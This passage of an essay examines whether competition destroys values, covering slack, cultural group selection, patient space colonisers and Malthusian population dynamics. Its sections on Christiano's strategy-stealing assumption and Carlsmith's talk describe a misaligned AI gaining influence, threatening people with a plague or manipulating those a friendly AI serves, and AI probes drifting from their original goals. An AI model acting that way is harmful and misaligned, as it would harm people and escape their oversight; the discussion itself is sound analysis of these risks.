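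Real people seem to lean towards survival. The laboratory study *Survival versus Profit Maximization in a Dynamic Stochastic Experiment* gave its subjects a similar choice about how much to withdraw at the risk of bankruptcy. They moved decisively towards the most profitable policy when it was also fairly safe, but kept hoarding more cash than was profitable when profit and survival conflicted sharply. The design ruled out ordinary risk aversion as the explanation, and the hoarding persisted when the feedback and framing were changed.

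### The three-part eye

Alexander developed his own account of how slack can be an advantage in *Studies On Slack* (2020). He imagines a planet of eyeless animals where an eye needs three parts, which have to evolve in order and are useless until all three are present. Each part requires an animal to eat 1% more food.

Suppose that each part also lowers an animal's number of surviving offspring by 1%. After 100 generations, a lineage with one part will have shrunk to 0.99<sup>100</sup>, or about 37%, of its original size relative to the eyeless animals. A lineage with two parts will have shrunk to 0.98<sup>100</sup>, or about 13%. The complete eye would be a huge advantage, but the animals must first go through two stages in which they are slightly worse off.

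If competition were so strict that the less fit animal always died, the one-part lineage would disappear at once. With a 1% disadvantage, a lineage that starts with 1,000 animals and shrinks by 1% a generation produces about 100,000 animals before it dies out, and any of them might have the mutation for the next part. At a 10% disadvantage it would produce only about 10,000. But without competition even a complete eye wouldn't spread, so an eye is most likely to evolve when competition is somewhere in between.

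Biologists picture this as a fitness landscape, which the geneticist Sewall Wright introduced in 1932. Each point on the landscape is a possible combination of genes, and its height is the fitness of an animal that has them. Strong selection takes a population up the nearest hill and keeps it there, even if a much higher peak stands across a shallow valley. Wright thought small, partly isolated populations could cross such valleys by chance. Alexander likewise lists islands and mountain valleys among the places where an unhelpful gene can spread by luck.

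He finds the same pattern in business. He says, while inviting experts to correct him, that Japan's post-war tariffs protected Toyota while it still made worse cars than the Americans and was working out a better way to build them. American tariffs were low enough for Toyota to compete in the United States later, and its methods then spread. Monopoly profits similarly paid for research at Bell Labs, which invented the transistor, and at Xerox, which developed much of the modern personal computer but wasn't the first to bring one to market.

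An animal can't choose to face weaker competition, and neither can a researcher whose job is up for review every year. Alexander therefore thinks slack often has to come from rules set by a larger body that is itself competing. His example is a university, which might grant tenure because researchers with time to think will eventually make it famous. But the spread of tenure is poor evidence that competition between universities produced it, because tenure seems to owe a good deal to teachers' campaigns in the nineteenth century, when many universities were already hundreds of years old.

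### What the surviving slack is for

This weakens the claim that competition must quickly eliminate whatever brings no immediate benefit. Reserves help firms and societies survive bad luck, and patience lets them reach improvements that rivals with less slack can't. Some slack should therefore survive selection, and may even spread because of it.

This doesn't mean anyone can spend that slack on the things Alexander wants to protect. If the cautious owner in the earlier example starts spending $400,000 a year on free concerts, on top of the $500,000 she already draws, her firm's chance of lasting forever falls from 88% to 34%, because the concerts drain the reserve just as dividends do. A rival firm with the same reserve and no concerts is much more likely to outlast hers, unless the concerts bring in customers.

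Mowshowitz's argument about shocks has the same gap. One of his readers noted that slack is an advantage in a shock only if people can use it to respond, and that every crisis threatens anything they can permanently give up to get through it. Another reader suspected that selection among societies would eventually lead to one that had traded much of its human value for still more resilience.

Slack also doesn't create good intentions. A reader of *Studies On Slack* remarked that a completely selfish researcher with tenure would spend his time playing video games. The university would consider that waste, though Alexander might consider it leisure worth having. Some values probably do survive under tenure, because a university can't easily tell a professor who is thinking about a ten-year project from one who is writing poems, so tenure protects both. If supervision became cheap and accurate,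 the university could keep paying for the long projects and stop paying for the poems.

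## The view that cooperative norms help groups win

A firm that spends its reserve on free concerts is weaker than a rival that doesn't. Fairness and trust, however, may help a group compete, because a group whose members can rely on one another often beats one whose members can't. Charles Darwin argued in *The Descent of Man* that a tribe of loyal, brave and sympathetic people, always ready to help one another, would defeat most other tribes. If he was right, competition between groups can strengthen some of the values that competition between individuals weakens.

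The modern version of this idea is cultural group selection, in which norms spread because the groups that hold them outgrow other groups, defeat them or attract imitators. On this view, a community may win because it coordinates, whereas Alexander fears that a community that coordinates only within its own borders will lose to outsiders who have given up more.

### Alexander's hopeful story

Alexander wrote his own version, a fable called "The Goddess of Everything Else", in August 2015, about a year after the Moloch essay. The Goddess of Cancer creates living things and orders them to "KILL CONSUME MULTIPLY CONQUER". Her rival, the Goddess of Everything Else, shows them that they can multiply better by joining together, so she never has to ask them to disobey. Single cells form bodies, animals form packs and hives, and people form villages and then civilisations, whose rulers find that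 art and peace make them richer. The Goddess of Cancer strikes back with tumours, with pack members who eat what others have hunted, and with wars, but the larger unions mostly survive.

The story states only part of the theory, because it never explains how the unions survive the cheats inside them. The ending also doesn't follow from the rest. Each union spreads because it helps its members multiply, but at the end the second goddess announces that humans no longer have any drive to multiply or conquer, and they settle the stars in contentment. A group that had kept the old drive would presumably outgrow them.

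### Losing in every group and gaining overall

In the 1970s the geneticist George Price developed an equation that separates what happens inside groups from what happens between them. Suppose that a fraction *p<sub>j</sub>* of the people in group *j* are cooperators and the rest are free riders, who enjoy the benefits of cooperation without contributing. Let *w<sub>j</sub>* be the average number of offspring per member of the group, where "offspring" can include anyone who learns a norm from them. Bars mark averages over the whole population, with larger groups counting for more. Then

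$$\bar{w}\,\Delta\bar{p} = \operatorname{Cov}(w_j, p_j) + \operatorname{E}(w_j\,\Delta p_j)$$

The left side is the change in the cooperators' overall share over one generation, multiplied by average growth. The covariance is positive if groups with more cooperators grow faster. The last term averages the change in cooperators' share within each group, giving more weight to faster-growing groups. It is negative if free riders do better than cooperators in the same group.

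In a simple example, two groups have 100 people each. Each person leaves one offspring, plus a bonus equal to the fraction of cooperators in their group, minus 0.2 if that person cooperates.

| | Group A | Group B | Both groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperators at the start | 80 of 100 (80%) | 20 of 100 (20%) | 100 of 200 (50%) |
| Offspring per cooperator | 1.6 | 1.0 | 1.48 |
| Offspring per free rider | 1.8 | 1.2 | 1.32 |
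| Cooperators a generation later | 128 of 164 (78.0%) | 20 of 116 (17.2%) | 148 of 280 (52.9%) |

Free riders' share rises within both groups, but cooperators' share of the whole population still rises because most of them live in the group that grows faster. The covariance is 0.072 and the term for changes inside groups is −0.032. Their sum, 0.04, divided by average growth of 1.4, gives the rise of 2.9 percentage points in cooperators' share.

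This gain doesn't last. If the groups keep growing by the same rules and never mix, the cooperators' share of the population peaks at about 60% in the fifth generation and then falls. By then most people live in group A, where the free riders' share is still rising. For cooperation to last, something has to renew the differences between groups or remove the free riders' advantage.

Researchers measure those differences with F<sub>ST</sub>, the share of the variation in a trait that lies between groups. It is 0 if every group has the same mix of people and 1 if everyone within each group is alike. *Why cultural distance can promote – or impede – group-beneficial outcomes* (Beheim and Bell, 2024) restates the classic result that, in cases like this one, cooperation spreads if F<sub>ST</sub> is greater than *c*/*b*, where *c* is what each cooperator gives up and *b* is the benefit each provides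 to the group. In the example, F<sub>ST</sub> is 0.36 and *c*/*b* is 0.2, so cooperation spreads.

### Why neighbouring cultures stay different

Even a little migration makes neighbouring groups genetically alike, because migrants pass on their genes. But migrants can change their habits, and their children usually grow up with the local ones. If newcomers copy the majority, the norms they brought disappear. People also copy those with high prestige, so each group follows its own few leaders and groups can drift apart by chance. Accents and dress help people recognise whom to copy.

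Cultural differences between groups can survive conquest. MindBlog's *Prosociality in large human groups more* (2009) quotes an argument that when winners routinely absorb the people they defeat, the two groups' genes mix but the newcomers learn the winners' norms. Selection can therefore act strongly on culture even where it acts weakly on genes.

Punishment also keeps norms in place. In the example, a penalty of 0.2 offspring would wipe out the free riders' advantage, and the term for changes inside groups would fall to zero. People would then cooperate out of self-interest, and competition would select between groups that enforce different norms. This process is much more plausible than one that relies on self-sacrifice. But a group that punishes deviants can enforce almost any norm, including a cruel or useless one.

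The Swiss language border offers a test of whether cultural differences survive close contact. People on either side are nearly identical genetically, yet *How culture shapes choices related to fertility and mortality* (2024) found stable cultural differences in their decisions about health and having children. Natural selection might be expected to act fairly directly on such decisions.

### How much groups differ

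Bell, Richerson and McElreath (2009), in *Culture rather than genes provides greater scope*, compared cultural and genetic differences between neighbouring countries using F<sub>ST</sub>, the share of total variation that lies between groups. They measured culture with the World Values Survey, which asks people about their attitudes and beliefs. The typical cultural F<sub>ST</sub> was more than ten times the genetic one.

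The genetics writer Razib Khan, in *Unitary mindfulness in collective action*, calculated from their medians that for a cooperative trait to spread through competition between groups, the group's net gain has to be about 14 times the individual's loss if the trait is cultural, and about 312 times if it is genetic. A norm that hurts its followers a little and helps their country a lot might meet the first condition, but it's hard to think of a gene that would meet the second.

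In 2006 the economist Samuel Bowles argued that genes for altruism could have spread this way among early humans. Groups fought often and lethally, and customs such as food sharing and monogamy reduced altruists' reproductive disadvantage within their own group. His argument also required groups to differ more genetically than modern neighbours do, and he used a baseline F<sub>ST</sub> of 0.076. At that level, altruism can spread if the group's gain is at least about 12 times the individual's loss, so it could spread as easily through genes as it does through culture in Khan's calculation. Bell and colleagues doubted that neighbouring groups differed so much, though they conceded that ancestral populations were smaller and may have drifted further apart than modern nations. The dispute matters less for norms, which can spread by cultural group selection whether or not Bowles was right about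 genes.

### How fast groups replace one another

Large differences between groups aren't enough for a norm to spread by cultural group selection if groups rarely fail. Soltis, Boyd and Richerson (1995), in *Can Group-Functional Behaviors Evolve by Cultural Group Selection?*, examined ethnographers' records of small societies in New Guinea to see how often whole groups died out. They concluded that a norm would need at least 500 to 1,000 years to spread this way.

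A rough calculation gives a similar answer. Suppose that 10% of the groups without a helpful norm die out in each 25-year generation, that no group with the norm does, and that the survivors fill the gaps in proportion to their numbers. The norm would then take about 1,100 years to spread from 1% of groups to half of them. If 20% died out each generation, it would take a little over 500 years. Real groups with the norm also fail sometimes, which would slow its spread.

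A group can also lose without collapsing, if its people copy the customs of a more successful neighbour or move there. This can work much faster than waiting for groups to collapse, and it is less brutal. But it depends on people's judgement of which group is doing well, and those who copy a rich neighbour may copy the wrong things.

### A test among Kenyan herders

In most of this research, researchers look at a cooperative norm and suggest that group competition produced it. Handley and Mathew (2020), in *Human large-scale cooperation as a product of competition between cultural groups*, instead tested the prediction that if competition between cultures shaped norms about whom to help, people should be more willing to help members of culturally similar groups.

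Researchers studied the Borana, Rendille, Samburu and Turkana, who herd livestock in northern Kenya and compete for pasture, water and cattle, sometimes in lethal raids. They asked 759 people from nine clans whether they agreed with 49 statements about local norms. Almost all of them also judged 16 imaginary situations in which someone could help or harm a stranger from the same clan, another clan or another ethnic group.

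Cultural differences were small between clans of the same ethnic group and between territorial sections of the Turkana (cultural F<sub>ST</sub> of 0.002 to 0.058), and larger between ethnic groups (0.087 to 0.215). F<sub>ST</sub> would be about 0.2 if 72% of one group and 28% of another equally large group accepted a norm. In a separate analysis of 27 adjacent ethnic groups in the Democratic Republic of Congo, the largest genetic F<sub>ST</sub> was 0.002, equivalent to about 52% against 48%.

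The results supported the prediction. When F<sub>ST</sub> rose from 0.05 to 0.15, the estimated chance that someone would endorse helping fell by nearly half. Differences in norms about raiding had the strongest effect. Geographical distance had no significant effect once the analysis accounted for cultural difference.

This last result is weaker than it sounds, because distance and cultural difference were so closely correlated (0.93) that their effects are hard to separate. Some critics of cultural group selection argue that seemingly distinct cultures are often gradual changes across a landscape. Handley and Mathew reply that raiding norms, which best predicted cooperation, had a weaker correlation with distance (0.63). The study also recorded, at a single point in time, what people said was right, and didn't observe any group growing because of its norms.

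In one exception, Rendille herders endorsed helping the Samburu more often than helping another Rendille clan, although the Samburu were culturally more distant. The Rendille are few and militarily weak, and they depend on the friendship of their stronger neighbours. Handley and Mathew suggest that Rendille elders may have deliberately shaped this norm. If so, people who recognise their own interests may become cooperative without centuries of selection.

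Beheim and Bell add that cultural distance doesn't always favour behaviour that helps a group. The simple rule about F<sub>ST</sub> assumes that cooperation requires the same sacrifice and brings the same benefit however many people cooperate. In other situations a behaviour is most beneficial when it is rare, and greater differences between groups can then hold back helpful behaviour. If groups on either side of a frontier have different goods to trade, selection might favour generosity to outsiders. The Kenyan pattern may therefore reflect competition over cattle and grazing more than a general law about culture.

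### Evidence from the history of states

Peter Turchin and three colleagues tested the idea on a much larger scale in *War, Space, and the Evolution of Old World Complex Societies* (2013). They simulated Africa, Europe and Asia from 1500 BCE to 1500 CE. In the model, institutions that held large societies together but took many resources to maintain spread mainly through warfare, which intensified as chariots and cavalry spread. The simulation explained 65% of the variation in where and when large states appeared, compared with 16% for a version without the spread of military technology.

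The simulation assumed that war selects institutions, so its success supports that assumption only indirectly. In 2022 Turchin and a larger team used a databank of historical societies to compare 17 possible causes of social complexity. The best-supported explanation combined more productive agriculture with military technology, especially iron weapons and cavalry. Both results fit the claim that competition builds large-scale cooperation. But the studies measure the size and organisation of states, and a large, well-organised state can treat its people terribly, as Rome did in keeping millions of slaves.

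According to Handley and Mathew, the most direct support for the theory so far is a finding that increased competition between firms caused more cooperation inside them. This is encouraging for anyone who hopes that groups can compete without killing each other, though a company's rules come from above, unlike herders' norms.

### The critics

The psychologist Steven Pinker argued in his 2012 essay *The False Allure of Group Selection* that applying Darwin's theory to groups adds little to ordinary history. Natural selection explains how things can look designed when nobody designed them, because it acts on random copying errors. But people often do design laws and armies, and a successful empire usually gets bigger instead of producing many copies of itself.

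He is right that this isn't the process that produced the eye, but the Price equation requires only a link between a group's norms and its growth, not random errors or copies of whole empires. *Towards a universal theory of competition and selection* (Fog, 2009) gives the example of a country that captures uninhabited land from its neighbour. The balance between the two cultures changes even though nobody changes their beliefs. Alexander's argument depends on which norms become common, whatever biologists call the process.

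Pinker's other main objection is more serious. A group can win by conscripting, bribing or indoctrinating its members, so its victories don't show that its members are selfless by nature. He would expect individuals to evolve some resistance to such treatment. If he is right, competition between groups may reward rulers who are good at exploiting people, which is not what Alexander wants to preserve.

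The biologists Stuart West, Claire El Mouden and Andy Gardner argue in *Sixteen Common Misconceptions about the Evolution of Cooperation in Humans* (2011) that group selection isn't a separate explanation of altruism, because the same mathematics can describe it as kin selection, in which altruists help others who are likely to share their genes. In large groups F<sub>ST</sub> is roughly equal to relatedness, so the rule given earlier is a version of the standard rule for helping relatives. They also object that culture explains how people come to behave in a certain way but not why the behaviour evolved.

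Supporters of cultural group selection can accept the mathematics, since two correct ways of counting will give the same result about whether cooperators increase. They answer the point about culture by saying that norms are inherited too and can change which genes succeed. Keeping cattle, for example, favoured adults who could digest milk. This seems a good answer where norms last for many generations, but it doesn't show that group competition explains human kindness better than family ties and reputation do. Supporters admit they can't yet say how much each contributes.

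### Which values win

Even if the supporters are right about the past, group competition protects a value only if that value helps a group win. The norms of the Turkana, for example, discourage cattle raids against nearly a million other Turkana but encourage raids on other ethnic groups. Warriors who show cowardice can expect a beating and a fine from men of their own age. In one area, raiding causes half of all deaths among adult men. Elders sometimes try to negotiate peace, but the norms persist. This cooperation is impressive, but it is also one of Alexander's traps, with ethnic groups competing instead of individual farmers.

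Cooperation can extend beyond a single ethnic group. The Borana in the study, whose form of Islam encourages generosity in general, were the most willing to help people from other ethnic groups. Handley and Mathew suggest that religions may be competing on a larger scale than ethnic groups do. Even so, the theory gives no reason to expect cooperation to extend to people who can neither help the group nor threaten it.

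Selection between groups also relies on conformity, because groups would soon stop being distinct if their members all behaved differently. It therefore gives little protection to eccentrics and dissenters. Art and leisure do well if they bind people together or attract newcomers. Otherwise, they are as exposed to competition as they were on the rats' island.

The process also needs many groups, some of which lose ground. Hanson complains that cultures now hardly ever fail. Imitation and migration still let people abandon bad norms, but they work less well as the remaining cultures become more alike. A gardener would end competition between groups, so it would have to deliberately maintain the norms that rivalry had supported.

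Alexander's argument about technology is harder to answer. Trust and fairness have helped groups win partly because armies and economies needed large numbers of willing people. If machines do the fighting and the work, human loyalty will contribute less to victory, however well the machines cooperate with one another. Suppose the maximum bonus in the two-group example falls from 1 to 0.5 while the penalty for cooperating stays at 0.2. Group A still outgrows group B, reaching 124 people in the next generation to group B's 106. But cooperators now fall from 50% of the population to 49.6%, so their share can start to fall while cooperation still makes groups stronger.

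## The view that patient agents can compete and keep their values

Cooperative norms survive competition between groups only while they help a group win. Several writers have proposed a strategy that could also preserve values with no competitive use. An agent using this strategy competes as hard as its rivals and puts almost no resources into what it cares about until the competition is over.

### Eudaimonians and Locusts

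In 2012 Carl Shulman, who studies the long-term future, imagined two civilisations that start colonising an empty universe from neighbouring stars at about the same time. The Eudaimonians want to fill star systems with people leading rich, happy lives. The Locusts only want to expand as fast as possible. Alexander's rat example suggests that the Locusts would end up with nearly everything. Shulman argues that the Eudaimonians would expand almost exactly as fast, because they can behave like Locusts until they reach the most distant galaxies and create good lives afterwards.

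The fastest way to spread is probably with probes that land, build more probes and send those on. Each probe needs an AI to guide it and an enormous store of astronomical and technical data. An instruction to produce welfare eventually might add one part in a billion to that data. Most of a probe's mass is engines, fuel and machinery, and little of it is data, so Shulman estimates that the instruction might slow travel by only a trillionth. While the Locusts travelled ten billion light-years, the Eudaimonians would fall a hundredth of a light-year behind, or less than four days at the speed of light. A civilisation that slowed itself by 1% to look after people on the way would fall 100 million light-years behind over the same distance.

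The trillionth is a guess, but the conclusion would change little if the true figure were a million times larger. The gap would then be 10,000 light-years, still small compared with the distance between most galaxies.

The expansion of the universe carries distant galaxies away, so probes can only ever reach those within some billions of light-years. The race to reach them ends before a disadvantage of one part in a trillion can matter. If probes could keep spreading forever, even that disadvantage would eventually be decisive, because the faster probes would surround the slower ones.

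The end of the race also limits waste. Hanson warned that colonisers might burn the "cosmic commons", for example by dismantling solar systems to travel slightly faster. Shulman's Eudaimonians would also do this wherever it increased the total resources they could eventually turn into good lives. They would stop as unclaimed galaxies ran out, and would have no reason to burn the last ones they reached.

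A probe's instructions would have to survive billions of years of copying. Living things mutate, but computers can compare several copies and correct the errors. If each copy of a digit is wrong one time in a million, a machine that keeps three copies and follows the majority is wrong about three times in a trillion. This guards against random errors, but it doesn't stop a probe from arriving at new goals as it learns. Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), an essay from a research group that studies the transition to advanced AI, suggests that people could also store the original AI and reload it from time to time to check that its successors still have the same goals.

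A commenter on Shulman's post, apparently Hanson, agreed that the plan could work for those who controlled a large fraction of the frontier at the start, but added that it requires a lot of foresight and self-control. Another commenter pointed out that it's easier to program patience into a probe than to find a patient human. But humans still have to decide to build such probes, and build them before less patient people launch their own.

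### Copying the winner's strategy

AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano makes a more general version of the argument in *The strategy-stealing assumption* (2019). He supposes that an AI with goals unlike ours controls 1% of the world's resources and humans control the rest. If the humans form 99 groups, each as good at gaining influence as the AI, then by symmetry they should end up with 99% of the influence. This assumes that a group of humans can copy any strategy the AI might use. For example, if the AI gets rich by trading shares, an AI that works for humans can make the same trades and give them the profits.

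The name comes from a proof about games such as noughts and crosses, where an extra move never hurts. The second player can't have a winning strategy, because the first player could make any opening move and then use that strategy himself.

In an earlier essay, *Why might the future be good?*, Christiano argued that evolution doesn't favour selfishness as such. Anyone who cares about the future has a reason to survive and gather resources, whatever they want the resources for. The artistic rats lost ground because they kept making art during the competition. Rats who loved art just as much but put it off would have kept up.

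Christiano lists eleven ways the assumption could fail. He thinks the most important is that people might learn to build powerful AI without learning how to choose its goals. If every such AI wanted paper clips, building one would be a good strategy only for someone who also wanted paper clips. A similar problem arises if institutions that chase short-term measures are much easier to build than others. Values also change between generations, which he considers the most obvious way the assumption has failed in the past. A sixteenth-century nobleman with very specific wishes for the future, for example, had few ways to act on them.

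People also have weaknesses that a paper-clip maximiser lacks. The maximiser could threaten them with a plague, or manipulate the person whose wishes a friendly AI is trying to carry out. People could protect themselves by avoiding contact with one another, but few would want to live that way. People may also be easier to persuade of some values than others, which would give the holders of those values a strategy that nobody else can copy.

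Bargaining is another problem. If 1% of agents threaten to destroy the world unless they get half of it, the other 99% can't usefully make the same threat. Agents who care little about catastrophe can take risks that others won't. AIs whose goals are easy to write down might combine into one efficient coalition while humans fail to agree. Christiano also considers the possibility that many civilisations like ours are simulated, but sees no clear reason why that would break the assumption.

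Christiano's last item is that people care about things other than long-run influence. If the AI spends all its wealth on gaining influence and humans spend only a tenth of theirs, the AI might end up with about 10% of the influence instead of 1%. He thinks this would be a one-time loss. That is right if people put a tenth of their wealth into a fund used only to gain influence, because the fund can grow as fast as the AI's wealth. But if they keep drawing on the fund to pay for present consumption, their share would keep shrinking.

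In the comments on the essay, Wei Dai objected that even a one-time loss could mean forfeiting much of what the universe has to offer. He also doubted that people could copy a strategy too subtle for them to understand. Christiano added that people might hand their resources to an AI with the wrong goals because doing so seemed like a good idea at the time.

He concludes that the assumption "isn't really true" but is close enough to the truth to be a useful starting point. He also notes that a large majority doesn't have to copy a harmful minority, because it can stop the minority instead. But that requires coordination, one of the brakes Alexander expects to fail.

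### Rivals who want the waste

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith, in *Video and transcript of talk on can goodness compete* (2025), separates two problems that he thinks Alexander's essay doesn't distinguish well enough. One is an arms race, in which both sides would rather have fewer weapons and so have a reason to agree on limits. The other is that good values are sometimes at a disadvantage against rivals who don't want the race to stop. A paper-clip maximiser would agree not to burn galaxies, because it needs them for paper clips, but locusts who enjoy burning things for its own sake would gain nothing from such a deal.

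It is unclear how much the Locusts would gain from their extra waste. With equal technology, the Eudaimonians would burn a galaxy whenever they expected to win more than one by doing so. Each additional galaxy the Locusts burned would therefore win them less than one in return, though the total could still be large. Carlsmith thinks much depends on whether defence is easier than attack in space, and he is surprised by how many people are sure that it is. If attack is easier, the Eudaimonians have to keep arming for as long as the Locusts exist, and may never get to create good lives.

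Carlsmith also thinks a world of Locusts might be less bleak than it sounds. They would probably need to be very intelligent, and if consciousness comes with any mind that can reflect on itself, they would be conscious. He is less hopeful about pleasure or kindness to the weak. *When Does Competition Lead to Recognizable Values* (2026), the transcript of a talk, discusses how human values might survive among many competing AIs. One possibility is that some human drives are useful to almost any agent that has to cooperate. A commenter on the talk replies that evolution could have produced tool-using social animals with instincts as different from ours as a crab's leg is from a mouse's. Competition might therefore preserve some kind of sociability, but not the kinds people care about.

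Locusts may also never appear. *We're not on track to explore the whole design space* (2026) accepts that ruthless strategies would probably win among equally intelligent AIs picked at random from all possible designs, but disputes that AI development is heading towards that kind of competition. This argument is reassuring only as long as developers keep choosing the designs.

### Patience in markets

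Economists have a more exact version of the argument. Blume and Easley (2006), in *If You're so Smart, why Aren't You Rich?*, ask which consumers keep a share of what an economy produces in the long run. In complete markets, where people can trade claims on every possible future event, the answer depends only on how patient they are and how accurate their beliefs are. In a companion paper, *The Market Organism* (2006), they give each trader *i* a survival index:

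$$s_i = \ln \beta_i - \sum_k \rho_k \ln\frac{\rho_k}{\rho^i_k}$$

Here *β<sub>i</sub>* is the weight the trader puts on consumption next year relative to this year, *ρ<sub>k</sub>* is the true probability of event *k*, and *ρ<sup>i</sup><sub>k</sub>* is the trader's estimate of it. The sum is zero if the estimates are right and positive otherwise. Any trader whose index is below the highest eventually consumes almost nothing.

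Suppose the events are tosses of a fair coin. A trader with *β* = 0.99 who thinks heads comes up 60% of the time has an index of about −0.030. A trader who knows the coin is fair but has *β* = 0.96 has an index of about −0.041. The first trader drives out the second, so enough patience can make up for a mistaken belief.

Every trader in this model has an income forever, and no trader starves because a rival works harder. But impatient traders sell claims on their future income to consume more now, and patient traders buy them. A trader's attitude to risk can affect how quickly this happens, but not whether it happens.

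This partly supports Shulman and Christiano. A music lover who saves as much as a miser and predicts the future as accurately is at no disadvantage. But the model has only one good, and incomes don't depend on what people do, so it doesn't cover people who earn less because they spend time playing music. Traders in the model also can't copy themselves or seize one another's property.

Even for trade alone, the result depends on complete markets. When people can't trade claims on every event, Blume and Easley find that tastes other than patience can affect who survives. The economist Tarek Coury shows that a range of beliefs then survives, some of them permanently wrong, however patient the traders are. Real markets are incomplete in many ways. For example, few people can sell a claim on all their future earnings, which protects impatient people from spending everything in advance. *A Case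 for Incomplete Markets* (Blume, Cogley and colleagues, 2015) argues that restrictions on trade can be desirable when people hold different beliefs.

The proof also assumes an upper limit on total resources. It still works if resources grow slowly, but may fail if they grow too quickly. It therefore applies better to a universe that colonisers have already divided up than to one they are still racing to fill.

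Few people today seem to be as patient as this strategy requires. In *Long Legacies And Fights In A Competitive Universe*, Hanson notes that financial returns have long been higher than economic growth, which suggests that investors care much less about the distant future than about the present. If investments return 5% a year and the economy grows by 3%, a fund that reinvests everything doubles its share of the economy about every 35 years. Part of the higher return is compensation for risk, however. A fund that lasts for centuries also has to survive taxes, wars and bad trustees.

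### When the waiting could end

Waiting works only if the competition ends, or at least eases, while patient agents still own something. In *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?*, Assadi names three things that could in principle stop competitive pressure: a world government, strong coordination between many powers, or a strong advantage for defenders. Only the last doesn't require rivals to share a government or reach an agreement. Forethought's essay describes how it might work in space. If star systems are much easier to defend than to attack, whoever settles one can keep it indefinitely and use its resources for anything. Castles and trenches gave defenders only a temporary advantage, but the essay suggests that advanced technology might make the advantage permanent.

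Such an advantage would also preserve whatever division of resources existed when it began, so the Eudaimonians would have to arrive early. Patience wouldn't help them if they were already shut out. In a podcast from November 2026, Tom Davidson of Forethought and Avi Parrack, a former researcher there, discuss why SpaceX could give the United States around 99% of the world's launch capacity, and whether it could use that lead to lock its rivals out of space.

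### Values that cannot wait

Shulman's Eudaimonians can wait because they want as many good lives as possible and don't mind when those lives take place. Other values lose something with every delay. A worker who gives up his free evenings until the competition is over never gets those evenings back, even if his descendants have all the leisure they want. A child can't postpone her childhood until her parents' country has beaten its rivals. If a government suspends democratic debate during an emergency, it makes the most important decisions without that debate, and citizens have to hope that it will later give up its emergency powers.

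Protecting these values takes resources every year, unlike storing an instruction in a probe. The amount may be small, though. Forethought estimates that a few minutes or hours of the Sun's energy could send small spacecraft to every star system in the Milky Way and to other galaxies. A civilisation could then keep its schools and free evenings at home while its probes raced to other stars. This seems to work for leisure and childhood if machines do all the competing and nobody attacks the home planet. It doesn't help while people still compete in person for jobs or fight in wars, because competing takes up their own time.

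Governments may also find it hard to protect their citizens in the meantime. At a 2025 workshop covered in *Summary of our Workshop on Post-AGI Outcomes*, Morgan MacInnes, presenting work with Allan Dafoe, argued that competition sometimes forces states to treat their own people badly. Liam Patell replied that if there are only two states, there is an equilibrium in which they maintain their citizens' welfare. This result is encouraging, but it assumes far fewer competitors than exist today.

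People who refuse to lie or exploit others also can't put off those scruples until they have won, because scruples concern how people compete. Christiano admits that strong scruples probably break his assumption "unless the majority can agree to crush anyone unscrupulous".

Democratic deliberation might be partly compatible with waiting. Shulman suggests that probes could carry an order to obey later instructions, so people at home could keep debating how to use the resources. Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* adds some hope that people could reach a very good future even if few possible futures are that good, just as engineers learned to build aircraft although most shapes of metal can't fly. But a probe that accepts new orders may also obey someone who has seized power at home or manipulated the voters.

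The safer course is to fix the instructions before launch, but then any moral mistakes in them will last as long as the probes do. *Persistent Path-Dependence* suggests that moral progress may require open debate and new generations who are free to reach their own views. If so, methods that protect a civilisation's values from mutation could also prevent it from improving them.

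## Whether growing populations always use up a surplus

Patient people still need something to live on while they wait, and Alexander doubts they will have it for long. He expects population growth to use up any surplus, as it did on the rats' island. The idea goes back to the English economist Thomas Malthus, who published it in 1798. It describes the world before about 1800 fairly well but has failed badly since. Whether it applies to minds that can be copied depends on why it failed for people.

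### The Malthusian model

Ashraf and Galor (2011), in *Dynamics and Stagnation in the Malthusian Epoch*, give a simple version. An economy has *L* workers, a fixed amount of land *X* and a level of technology *A*. Income per worker is

$$y = \left(\frac{AX}{L}\right)^{\alpha}$$

where *α*, a number between 0 and 1, measures how much land matters to production. Each extra worker leaves less land for the others, so income falls as population rises. Parents spend a fixed fraction *γ* of their income on children, and each child costs *ρ*. For simplicity each child has one parent, so a parent has *γy*/*ρ* children. The population holds steady when that number is exactly one, which happens when income is

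$$\bar{y} = \frac{\rho}{\gamma}$$

This is subsistence, and technology doesn't appear in it. Suppose *α* is one half and an invention doubles *A*:

| Generations after the invention | Population | Income per worker |
|---|---|---|
| Just before | 100 | 100 |
| 0 | 100 | 141 |
| 1 | 141 | 119 |
| 2 | 168 | 109 |
| 3 | 183 | 104 |
| In the long run | 200 | 100 |

The invention ends up supporting twice as many people at the old income.

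The subsistence level in this sense rises if children cost more or if parents want fewer of them, so a society where people marry late can stay fairly comfortable even at subsistence. *From Malthusian Disequilibrium to the Post-Malthusian Era*, a study of Germany between 1730 and 1870, separates the preventive check, by which low wages reduce births, from the positive check, by which low wages increase deaths. Both stop population growth, but people would much rather live under the preventive check.

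### What happened before 1800

If the model is right, places with better technology should have had more people, but not richer ones. Ashraf and Galor tested this for the years 1, 1000 and 1500. Since more people may produce more inventions, they needed a measure of technology that population growth hadn't caused. They used the time since each country's inhabitants took up farming, which depended partly on which wild plants and animals happened to live nearby.

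Among the 31 countries with income estimates for 1500, a 1% longer history of farming was associated with 1.34% higher population density but only 0.16% higher income. Land that was 1% more productive was associated with 0.58% higher density and 0.04% higher income. Neither effect on income was statistically distinguishable from zero.

The finding about density is much firmer than the one about income. Ashraf and Galor had density figures for 147 countries in 1500, enough to check the result using the number of local species that people could domesticate. They had too few income figures to repeat that check. Their income estimate is also too imprecise to rule out that a country that had farmed for twice as long as another was about a third richer. And the income figures are reconstructions, so whoever made them may have assumed Malthus was right. When Ashraf and Galor gave more weight to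 the countries with better data, the effect of farming history on income in the year 1000 became marginally significant, though it stayed small.

Historians know far more about England and still disagree. Clark (2013), in *1381 and the Malthus delusion*, defends the view that English incomes fluctuated without any trend before the Industrial Revolution, but Stephen Broadberry and others estimated that they tripled between 1270 and 1800. Clark says the poll tax returns of 1379–81 show that only 56–59% of the population worked in farming. A very poor country would have needed more of its people to grow food. Clark and McComb, in *Before the Dawn*, add evidence from workers' meals, the share of animal products in the diet, housing and people's heights.

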